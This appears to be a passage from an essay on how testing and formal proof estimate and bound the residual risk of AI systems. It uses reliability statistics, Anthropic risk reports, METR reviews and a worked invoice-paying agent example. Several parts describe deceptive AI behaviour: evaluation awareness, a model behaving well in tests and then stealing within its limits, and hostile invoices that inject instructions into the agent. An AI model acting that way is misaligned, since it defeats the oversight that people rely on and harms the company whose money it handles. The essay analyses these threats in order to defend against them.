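Evaluators can list their premises as verifiers do, and some have begun to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about misaligned models as eight numbered claims, then lists ways it could be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and that models may be better at covert action than they appear. The seventh claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company's list of dangers omits nothing important. The modeller of the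 battery shed relied on the same claim without writing it down. Reviewers can now challenge Anthropic's claim, but to refute it they would have to think of a danger that the company missed.

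## How each side counts and accepts the risk that remains

Neither testing nor proof eliminates all risk from a complicated system, so somebody has to estimate roughly how much remains and decide whether it is small enough to accept.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. It passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a certain value of *p* would make such a clean record less than 5% likely, a statistician rejects that value. The largest value she cannot reject satisfies

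(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

For small *p* the left side is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>, and e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method, meaning that people who use it on many systems will set the limit too low at most one time in twenty.

Dalrymple and colleagues infer that a self-driving car fails less than once in a million miles. At this level of confidence, that inference requires three million miles without a failure, not one million.

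Aviation's target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this directly would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that nobody can measure software reliability at this level. They also considered running several separately written versions of a program and taking a vote. The calculated reliability is excellent if the versions fail independently, but confirming that independence would require another test too long to run.

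If a chatbot answers 100,000 test prompts without a dangerous reply, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. If people use it a billion times a day, it could still give up to about 30,000 dangerous replies a day. To lower that limit to three a day, testers would need a billion prompts answered without a dangerous reply.

A developer can run many copies of a chatbot at once, and at 1,000 prompts a second, a billion prompts take less than 12 days. Grading a billion answers is harder. If the grader notices only one dangerous reply in a hundred, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 300/*n*. The prompts also have to resemble what users will ask, and strictly speaking, the count restarts from zero whenever the developer changes the model.

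*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, does the same calculation for self-driving cars. American traffic crashes killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take them 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Commercial fleets are now much larger than a hundred cars, but they drive those miles on public roads, and their software changes along the way.

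Littlewood and Strigini (1993) put the problem in a way that is easier to feel in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Assume that someone has no idea of a program's failure rate and then watches it run for *t* hours without failing. Under a standard way of expressing such ignorance, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours is

*t*/(*t* + *s*).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one is 50%. The chance is 9% for another 10,000 hours and 0.1% for another million. An assessor who already has good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but she will end up believing that it fails once per billion hours only if she believed nearly that before the test.

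### Estimating failures nobody has seen

A language model calculates a probability for every token it might produce, so its testers can sometimes measure how close it came to giving a bad answer. This gives them an advantage over testers of aircraft.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model will behave in a specified harmful way, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. Most of these probabilities are tiny, so the researchers look at the largest ones and at how the largest value grows as they add prompts. It grows regularly enough that they can fit a curve to the largest probabilities from, say, a few thousand prompts and extend it to predict the largest among a few million. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

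The method assumes that users' prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. An attacker breaks the first assumption because he does not draw prompts at random. The second could fail if a kind of prompt missing from the sample sets off the behaviour in a different way, such as through a planted trigger phrase.

Another method, called importance sampling, tests risky prompts more often than users would send them and corrects for the difference. If testers draw risky prompts a hundred times as often, they count each failure on one as a hundredth of a failure. The resulting estimate is right on average and takes far fewer trials. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) compared versions of importance sampling with other techniques and found that it could estimate probabilities much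 too small for ordinary sampling. They used small models and inputs with an exactly known distribution. Nobody knows the exact distribution of prompts that chatbot users send, and testers can only oversample the kinds of risk they have thought of.

Real incidents are also hard to turn into rates. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude during tests found one per 47,000 transcripts, and its wider search found one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider search included many transcripts in which a break-in was hardly possible. The four incidents also shared a cause, so they are far from independent trials. The company can still report that it found four incidents and what they had in common.

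### The chance that the argument is wrong

A verifier seems to escape these statistics, since a proof covers every case in its model. Her remaining risk lies in the premises. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) wrote down how to count it in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about risks with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound, premises included. Then

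P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)·P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)·P(not *A*).

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety argument supplies only the first factor, P(*X*|*A*), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound.

Suppose a verifier proves that an AI system running a power grid has at most a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a disastrous blackout. Suppose also that an expert thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, such as a variable missing from the world model. The total risk then depends almost entirely on how dangerous the system would be if the argument were flawed.

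| Chance of disaster per year if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 11 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |

In the third row, the total is 10,000 times the proved bound. If the verifier spends another year tightening her bound to one in a trillion, the total falls by about 0.01%. If she spends the year checking premises instead, and cuts the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1%, the total falls by 90%.

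The first row matters too, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. The battery shed would have been safe despite a faulty proof if its fan had happened to run all winter. Critics who point out that a premise may be false show that the bound is unreliable, but they still have to say how bad the outcome could be if the bound doesn't hold.

Ord and his co-authors give the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The bomb's designers expected about 6 megatons because they thought one of the two kinds of lithium in it would contribute nothing. It did contribute, so the explosion reached 15 megatons, and fallout spread over inhabited islands. More careful arithmetic would not have corrected their estimate. Errors of arithmetic and logic are about the least likely faults in a machine-checked proof, so nearly all of P(not *A*) comes from the specification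 and the world model.

The same formula applies to testing. The chatbot's limit of 3 in 100,000 holds only if it behaves in use as it did in the tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it recognises tests and behaves better in them, and that in this case it fails once in 100 real uses. The estimated failure rate then rises to about 1 in 1,000, more than thirty times the limit calculated from its clean test record. At a billion uses a day, the expected number of daily failures is about a million instead of 30,000.

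### How certification engineers can reason

DO-178C assigns software no failure rate, but statisticians have another way to explain why careful work might justify trust. Software that contains no dangerous fault will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) therefore consider the probability *q* that a program has no such fault. The chance that the fleet completes its whole life without a dangerous failure is at least *q*, whatever the failure rate of a faulty program would be.

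This changes what a clean record is worth. Suppose the reviews, tests and records make an assessor 90% sure that the software has no dangerous fault, and the fleet then flies a million hours without trouble. If the software is faulty, let *y* be the chance that it survives a million hours. The chance of a second clean million is

(0.9 + 0.1·*y*²)/(0.9 + 0.1·*y*).

The chance of another clean period of the same length is lowest when *y* is about 0.49, and even then it is 97%. For the observer who started out knowing nothing, it was only 50%. Confidence can keep building in this way if a fleet grows gradually, which fits Downer's view that people made aviation safe by learning from aircraft in service.

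The 90% is the weak point because it comes from judgement about the quality of the work, and no standard defines how many completed objectives make a program 90% likely to be free of dangerous faults. A verifier's P(*A*) has the same weakness. Although the two camps disagree about evidence, both need a probability that somebody did intellectual work correctly.

This reasoning barely applies to frontier models. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has known faults, so *q* is close to zero for everyday failures. A developer might still argue that a model is probably free of one particular fault, such as a hidden goal, but the clean record supporting this has to come from a period when the model had the ability and the opportunity to act on such a goal.

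### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument from assessors' confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway (2017), of NASA, examined twelve such techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The inventors had usually shown a plausible result in one example, and had seldom tested their technique by experiment or against history. Graydon and Holloway changed the examples in plausible ways and got implausible results. They concluded that such techniques need much more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

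Suppose an argument has ten claims, each of which rules out one hazard. An assessor is 99% sure of nine of them but only 10% sure of the tenth, which is that the building will not explode. Averaging these figures gives 90%, which looks fine, while multiplying them gives a more sensible 9%. But if the writer forgets about explosions and submits only the other nine claims, the product rises to 91%, so the omission makes the argument look ten times better.

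This is also a problem for Ord and his colleagues' formula, because P(not *A*) is a number of this kind. The formula is still useful with rough values, since it shows which of the four quantities matters. But if someone enters a rough value such as 1%, quoting the total to three digits overstates its precision.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) takes a different approach. The people who write the safety case have to search for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the battery shed, one defeater is that hydrogen might collect under the roof instead of mixing with the air. The engineers can show that it doesn't, add a vent, or leave the question open. If they leave it open, they record it as a residual doubt and judge how much risk it poses. Somebody then has to accept the residual doubts, both individually and together.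 Assessors can use probabilities to compare arguments or to decide where less work would be enough, but only after the argument holds together logically.

They want the finished argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that its writers cannot think of any credible new information that would overturn it. A decision-maker learns more from a list of open doubts than from a single percentage. But people looking for reasons the argument might fail can miss what everybody in their field misses. Before the 1988 Aloha accident, Boeing's engineers could have searched sincerely for doubts and still not listed that kind of failure.

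Bloomfield and Rushby still make some use of numbers. They define assurance as a rationally justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound. They think much successful work on making AI more reliable falls short of assurance because nobody has justified such a claim.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want society to decide in advance how much risk to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a societal risk curve, which limits how often per year events of each size may happen. Britain's Health and Safety Executive gave one point on such a curve in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above one in 5,000.

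With a curve of this kind, a verifier has a definite limit to prove, and the company that wants to sell the product no longer decides how much risk is acceptable. But the verifier has to compare the total risk with the limit, not just the part covered by the proof. If the limit for a disastrous blackout is one in a million a year, the proved bound of one in a billion is a thousand times lower than it needs to be, but the total of one in 100,000 from the third row of the table is ten times too high. No country has yet drawn such a curve for AI.

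Under most British safety law, by contrast, employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a mining death, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as normally intolerable, and one below 1 in a million as needing little further attention. Between those limits, the employer must keep looking for reasonable improvements.

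ALARP is attractive for AI because it does not depend on an exact estimate of the risk. An inspector can ask why a company left out a known precaution, whatever the probabilities are. But in practice, most answers to that question come from established good practice, which hardly exists for frontier models. People would also argue about costs. A developer might count the sales lost by releasing a model a month late, and if competitors are close behind, almost any delay could look disproportionate.

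AI companies use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. The thresholds don't include an acceptable number of deaths per year or the probability that the extra protection will work. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must define risk tiers by what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also leave a safety margin, justify their criteria, and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. These requirements impose real discipline, but each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has stayed within it.

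A company can also move its risk limit. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its February and August risk reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new wording on research acceptable. He worries that the weapons threshold is now based only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts, when there may be other routes to a weapon. He accepts that companies sometimes need to relax their rules, because otherwise they would never adopt strict ones, but he wants them to keep to a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless.

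Anthropic's report considers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, which is the risk they add given that other companies' models exist. Marginal risk is relevant to whether one company's restraint would help. But it is a poor basis for accepting risk, because each of ten companies could truthfully say that it adds little to a danger all ten created together.

### "Low" and "very low"

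Anthropic's verbal risk ratings rose during 2026. In February, it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Its rating for Claude Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August, its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings was "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists.

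A reader can see the direction of these changes but not their size. Intelligence agencies have had the same problem. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled that his office had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

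The August report divides the risk from misaligned models into parts according to whether Anthropic knows about the problem and how widely it shows up. Each part is the probability that the problem exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The report gives most of these values in words, such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

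Multiplying factors like this can give the wrong answer when one fact affects several of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a severe flaw that Anthropic has not noticed, and that safeguards normally stop 90% of the harm. Multiplying 1% by the 10% of harm that gets through gives 0.1%. But if the flaw escaped notice because the model is good at hiding what it does, the safeguards would probably miss it too, and the figure is closer to 1%. thezvi makes this objection to the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to contain such a flaw. Anthropic concedes the general point that many of its other claims would fail if the first one, that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, were false.

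Anthropic says the claims add up to a "very low" risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. In effect, it allowed for P(not *A*) without giving it a value. thezvi agrees with the "low" rating, although he finds several of the arguments for it weak.

An event during the year shows why the allowance was sensible. Anthropic discovered that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months in a channel used by contractors, affecting 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The company had not known this when it rated the risk from known weapons in February, so people were relying on a conclusion with a false premise. In August it corrected the assessment, but still rated the risk no higher than "low".

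The dispute with METR was about automated research, specifically the risk that AI speeds up AI development so much that people lose control of the process or power shifts dangerously. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from this was very low. METR judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. In August, Anthropic rated the risk "low".

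METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but disagrees about the early-warning threshold, which METR thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model crosses that threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but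 added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

Nobody can measure research speed accurately enough to tell a 1.97-fold speedup from a twofold one. In its own study of the situation in October, METR found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Measurement error alone gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

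The uncertainty was so large that "not yet by a factor of 2" was a poor summary. An early-warning threshold should arguably count as crossed when a company can't show that it hasn't crossed it, which is how Anthropic treated the CB-1 threshold for known weapons. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the company had already crossed the research threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

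METR could dispute the threshold in this detail because Anthropic had expressed it as a number. The two organisations agreed on the word "low", which had no comparable calculation behind it.

Outsiders are in a worse position than METR to judge the risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, and Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers judging whether the risk from automated research is "low" therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR admits they must do so "much more than would be ideal". The conditions were different for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section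 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

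## Ways to combine proofs with evaluations

Engineers who build aircraft and computer chips have long used both proof and testing on the same product. They prove properties of small parts, test the whole, and use some of the tests to check the proofs' assumptions. Much of this approach also applies to AI agents, but the calculations that make the combination attractive depend on conditions that an AI system can violate.

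### Prove the parts, test the whole

A developer who uses DO-333, the supplement that lets proofs replace some of the tests in DO-178C, must write the requirement in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify the claim that the method never reports a false property as true, and state and defend every assumption.

For the thrust reversers, four tests were enough at level A, while a proof would cover all eight combinations of wheels and levers. But by measuring which code the tests ran, engineers could also find code that served no requirement, such as a leftover maintenance routine that resets the fuel gauge. A proof about the reversers would succeed with that routine still in place. DO-333 therefore requires other checks instead of coverage measurement. The developer has to show that the requirements specify what happens for every input, that no output depends on an input it shouldn't,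 and that no unexplained code remains.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy et al., 2013) describes how Airbus proved properties of individual functions instead of testing each one. If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the property survives compilation. Some tests on the aircraft's own computer are still compulsory because, as Fetzer argued, a proof about code can't establish that the code and the machine work together.

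An expensive bug gave chip makers a reason to take up proof. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor was found to get some divisions wrong because five entries were missing from an internal table, and the company set aside $475 million to deal with it. There are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> pairs of double-precision numbers, so nobody can test a divider on all of them. Proof can cover them all, though a commercial tool may need seven and a half hours for one divider, even after engineers have split up the problem. Kaivola and colleagues (2009) report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* that they verified the part of the processor that carries out its basic operations and dropped the usual coverage-driven tests of it. The work took about twenty person-years.

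Nobody proves a whole processor correct in this way, because every extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. Instead, engineers simulate the complete design running many programs. They can also use these simulations to test the assumptions behind their proofs. Suppose the proof about the divider assumes that the rest of the chip never sends it a new division before it has finished the last one. Engineers can check that assumption during every simulation. If the check fails, the proof doesn't apply to the real chip, even though the theorem is true.

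### Checking real code against a proved model

Amazon used a similar division of labour for Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, such as a rule that nurses may read the records of patients on their own ward. The engineers wrote a small model of Cedar and proved properties of it, for example that a rule forbidding access always overrides a rule allowing it. Customers run a different program, written in Rust for speed, and the engineers proved nothing about it directly. They connect the two through differential testing, in which they generate random rules and requests, give them to both the model and the Rust program, and investigate whenever the decisions differ.

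*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that the proof work exposed 4 bugs and random testing another 21, some of them in parts of Cedar that the formal model leaves out. The proofs also ruled out mistakes in the model that random tests might have missed, and without the model, the testers would have had no reliable way to tell a wrong decision from a right one. The bug counts therefore don't mean that testing was five times as useful.

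Researchers can also use a formal model to generate tests. Donaldson's group used its model of SPIR-V, a language for graphics processors, to generate programs with unusual control flow. They forced each program to follow a randomly chosen route and had it record the route it actually took. If the two differed, the compiler was at fault. The tool they used, Alloy, checks every case up to a certain size, which puts it between testing and proof. All the problems it revealed in the official rules showed up in small examples, and much larger searches found no more. A larger counterexample could still exist, and Donaldson regards the result as giving the same kind of confidence as tests, but more systematically.

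*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an unusually clear example, from Linux, of a proof checker that is itself the weak part. Users can load small programs into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, once a built-in verifier has found them safe. The verifier over-approximates what a program can do, so it rejects some safe programs. Suppose a program writes *u* bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then at most 800 − *u* more bytes after them. It can never write past byte 800. But the verifier tracks the second write's starting point and length separately, each as a value between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the program might reach byte 1,600.

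Researchers had therefore built an extension that accepts a proof of safety from outside the kernel. The proof for this program has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Users don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, an arrangement Tegmark and Omohundro recommend, but they do have to trust the checker. The existing checker had about 5,000 lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it while describing it formally. It applied some invalid rules of algebra, accepted some steps without checking them, and in places read memory it shouldn't. An attacker could have forged a proof that a dangerous program was safe.

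They replaced it with Keel and proved in Lean that Keel accepts a proof only if the safety condition holds, never misuses memory, and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. They still had to trust the part of Linux that writes the statement to prove, the descriptions of C and of the kernel's functions, the software that prints Keel as C code, and the compiler. So they also tested the finished program on 1,891 separate proofs and used differential testing on another 64 million fuzzed ones. Of the 1,891, Keel accepted every proof that the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected. It rejected the forgeries and was 1.3 times as fast.

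By the 3/*n* rule, 64 million inputs without a fault would put the fault rate below about one in 21 million. On its own that would be weak evidence about security, because an attacker doesn't send typical inputs. Together with the proof it is worth much more. The proof covers the logic for every input, so the tests only have to expose mistakes in what the proof trusts, and a bad description of C or a faulty printer will often spoil many inputs at once. (Not always, as CompCert's trouble with one large negative number showed.)

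### One tested channel and one that may be perfect

Some nuclear reactors have two separate systems that can shut them down, a complicated one run by software and a simpler one. Engineers call each system a channel, and each occasion when it has to act a demand. As with the two pedestrian detectors, an assessor can't multiply the channels' failure rates to get the chance that both fail, because a demand that makes one fail may well make the other fail too. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 separately written versions of one program. In a million tests, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

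Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to multiply that avoids this problem. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), they assume that one channel is complicated and has a measured failure rate. The other is so simple, and has been so thoroughly analysed, that it may contain no faults. For this second channel they use the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

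Let *F* be the event that the tested channel fails on a demand picked at random, and *I* the event that the verified channel is imperfect. Both channels can fail together only if *F* and *I* are both true, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(*F* and *I*) = P(*F*|*I*)·P(*I*) = P(*F*)·P(*I*).

The last step requires a more believable kind of independence than before. Learning that the simple channel has a flaw somewhere must not change the chance that the complicated one fails on this particular demand. The bound holds however closely the two channels' failures are related, because it already assumes the worst case, in which a flawed simple channel fails every time the complicated one does.

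If the tested channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the verified channel is imperfect, both fail on at most one demand in 100,000. About 3,000 clean trials would support the one-in-1,000 figure for the tested channel. Testing the pair together would take 300,000 clean trials to support the one-in-100,000 figure.

The result is an average over what the assessor doesn't know, and it can mislead because the simple channel either has a flaw or doesn't. With these numbers, there is a 99% chance that the pair never fails and a 1% chance that it fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. An insurer of thousands of unrelated systems can rely on the average, but someone with only one reactor may care more about the 1% chance.

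An assessor is also unsure of the two probabilities, and this can bring dependence back. Suppose she doesn't know whether a careful or a careless company built the system, and thinks each equally likely. With a careful company, the tested channel fails once in 10,000 demands and the simple one has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw. With a careless company, the figures are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. If she multiplies the two averages, she gets about 1 in 3,900 for the chance of both. The correct figure is about 1 in 2,000, because a company that does bad work on one channel tends to do bad work on the other.

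Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by assigning a probability *C* to a shared misunderstanding that defeats both channels. The bound becomes *C* + (1 − *C*)·P(*F*)·P(*I*), using best estimates for P(*F*) and P(*I*). If *C* is much larger than the product P(*F*)·P(*I*), more testing or more proof would barely change the total, and the assessor should look for what everyone involved might have misunderstood.

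A second AI model that watches the first can't replace the simple channel, because nobody could plausibly argue that the second model has no faults. That leaves only the two models' ordinary failure rates to multiply, which is valid only if the models fail independently. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated, even between models from different companies.

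### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The company has $2 million in the bank. It wants to make sure that the agent never pays out more than $50,000 in a day and never pays an account that staff haven't approved. The agent has no access to the bank. It sends each payment to a small filter, which keeps a running total, *spent*, and works like this:

1. Reject the payment unless the account is on the approved list and the amount is above zero.
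2. Reject it if the amount is greater than 50,000 − *spent*.
3. Otherwise add the amount to *spent* and pass the payment to the bank.

The proof uses the invariant 0 ≤ *spent* ≤ 50,000. At midnight *spent* returns to 0. Step 1 lets only positive amounts through, so the total never goes down during the day. Step 2 lets through payments of at most 50,000 − *spent*, so the new total is at most 50,000.

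Attempting the proof would expose some easy mistakes to make. Without the check for positive amounts, the agent could ask to pay minus $1 million, which would lower the total enough to let a huge payment through. If step 2 compared *spent* + *amount* with 50,000 on a 32-bit machine, a request for $2,147,483,647 could make the sum wrap round to a negative number, as in the midpoint program, and pass the check.

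Evaluators give the agent 30,000 realistic tasks and it never attempts a forbidden payment, so its rate of such attempts is probably below 1 in 10,000. If an assessor puts the chance of a flaw in the filter at 1%, the combined bound is one forbidden payment per million tasks. Showing this by testing alone would take three million tasks. The 1% is a judgement, but the filter is a program of only three steps, so people can at least argue about the figure sensibly.

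The company has to defend several claims besides the theorem, and different people are in the best position to attack each of them.

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumptions | Who tests the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter never approves a forbidden payment | Machine-checked proof | The model matches the real clock, arithmetic and compiler, and only one copy of the filter runs | Engineers who fuzz the compiled filter against the model and start several copies |
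| No payment avoids the filter | Review of passwords and network connections | The agent can't find or obtain another way into the bank | Outside attackers whom the company pays to try |
| The agent attempts a forbidden payment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 trials | Real tasks resemble the trials, and the agent behaves the same in both | Evaluators who compare the trials with records from use |
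| The approved list contains only real suppliers | Staff check every new account | Nobody can trick the staff, and the agent can't edit the list | Auditors who try to register a false supplier |
| The company can bear a loss of $50,000 a day | Its accounts | Somebody notices before many such days go by | Managers who rehearse an incident |

People tend to overlook the assumption that only one copy of the agent is running. If the company starts another copy to handle more invoices, each keeps its own total, so together they can spend $100,000 even though each copy satisfies the theorem.

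The filter also gives evaluators a safe way to count serious failures in real use, which they normally lack. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a million tasks would produce about 100 attempts for the filter to stop and record. If staff find 2,000, they learn that the trials understated the rate twentyfold, without losing any money. Downer thinks airliners became safe because people could study so many failures in service. A filter lets a company study an agent's attempts without suffering the harm, as long as somebody reads the records.

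Blocking a payment does little harm here, because a person can approve it later. On an aircraft, though, a needless intervention may itself cause an accident, so Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to a monitor that acts when it shouldn't. The total then has to include the probability of such an accident as well.

### Where the multiplication fails

Now suppose the agent sometimes believes false invoices. A criminal takes over an approved supplier's account and bills the company $9,000 for work nobody did, and the agent pays. The filter meets its specification but lets the payment through. It therefore provides no second channel against this harm, and the chance that it is "imperfect" in this respect is 100%.

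The bound also applies to a demand picked at random. A criminal could hide instructions to the agent in an invoice and keep rewriting them until they work. The agent's record on ordinary tasks gives the company very little evidence about such an attack, and the assessor should assume that someone will try it.

| Situation | Chance that the agent attempts it | Chance that the filter is flawed for it | Bound |
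|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task, forbidden payment | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Hostile invoice, forbidden payment | Up to 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Ordinary task, false invoice within the limits | 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Hostile invoice, false invoice within the limits | Up to 1 | 1 | None |

In the second row, the evaluation is worth nothing, but the proof is worth as much as before because a perfect filter works no matter who chooses the payments. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues that proof is attractive mainly because it can block attacks that nobody foresaw, provided that people wrote the right specification. But the 1 in 100 chance applies to the filter as a whole, not to each attack. If the filter has a flaw and a criminal finds it, he can use it every day until somebody stops him.

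A model with aims of its own would also choose its demands. It could behave well through all 30,000 trials. In use, it would have no reason to try to exceed the filter's limits, because it could steal within them. These thefts would fall under the third row of the table, where the company relies on the agent alone. The filter would still limit the damage to $50,000 a day, which is a real benefit, but the agent could take $1.5 million over 30 days.

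Independence can fail as well. AI now writes much of the code and most of the long proofs, so the company might ask the model behind the agent to write the filter too. The proof checker won't catch a specification that leaves out something the model later uses. A flaw in the filter would then make misbehaviour by the agent more likely, and the company could no longer multiply the two failure probabilities. It would be safer to have people write or at least review the specification, and to give the agent no access to it.

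These limits matter even more for filters that try to recognise harmful text. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, announced a mathematical proof, built on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that attackers can always get round such guardrails. It concluded that AI developers need to keep monitoring and updating their defences. This kind of result doesn't apply to the invoice filter, which compares numbers and looks up an account rather than judging whether a payment is honest. The filter therefore can't distinguish an honest payment from a dishonest one.

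### Where proof is going into AI systems now

People who work on formal methods for AI mostly aim to apply them to the software around the model. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls attempts to verify the learned part a "nonstarter" and favours hardening infrastructure. Hatfield-Dodds, usually a critic of such proposals, agrees that the learned part is far too large for verification tools. The post uses the Swiss cheese model of safety, in which defences are stacked because each has different weaknesses. One module in the stack may be verified, but the stack as a whole can still fail because no proof closes the gap between the specification and the world.

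RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies this to the buildings where models run. It proposes centres with few features, fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, and reserves formal methods for the components that need the most assurance. The report says that people could build these centres with existing technology, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because the restrictions make them awkward for general use. The restrictions also make verification easier, because software that never changes needs only one proof and a machine with few connections leaves less to model.

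Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) asked experts how formal methods could put guaranteed boundaries on AI in critical infrastructure. It contrasts nondeterministic AI with deterministic formal methods. This is a slightly odd way to describe the difficulty, because a boundary that holds for every possible output holds even when the AI behaves randomly, as with the drone or the invoices. The hard part is finding a boundary that is exact enough to prove and still prevents most of the harm.

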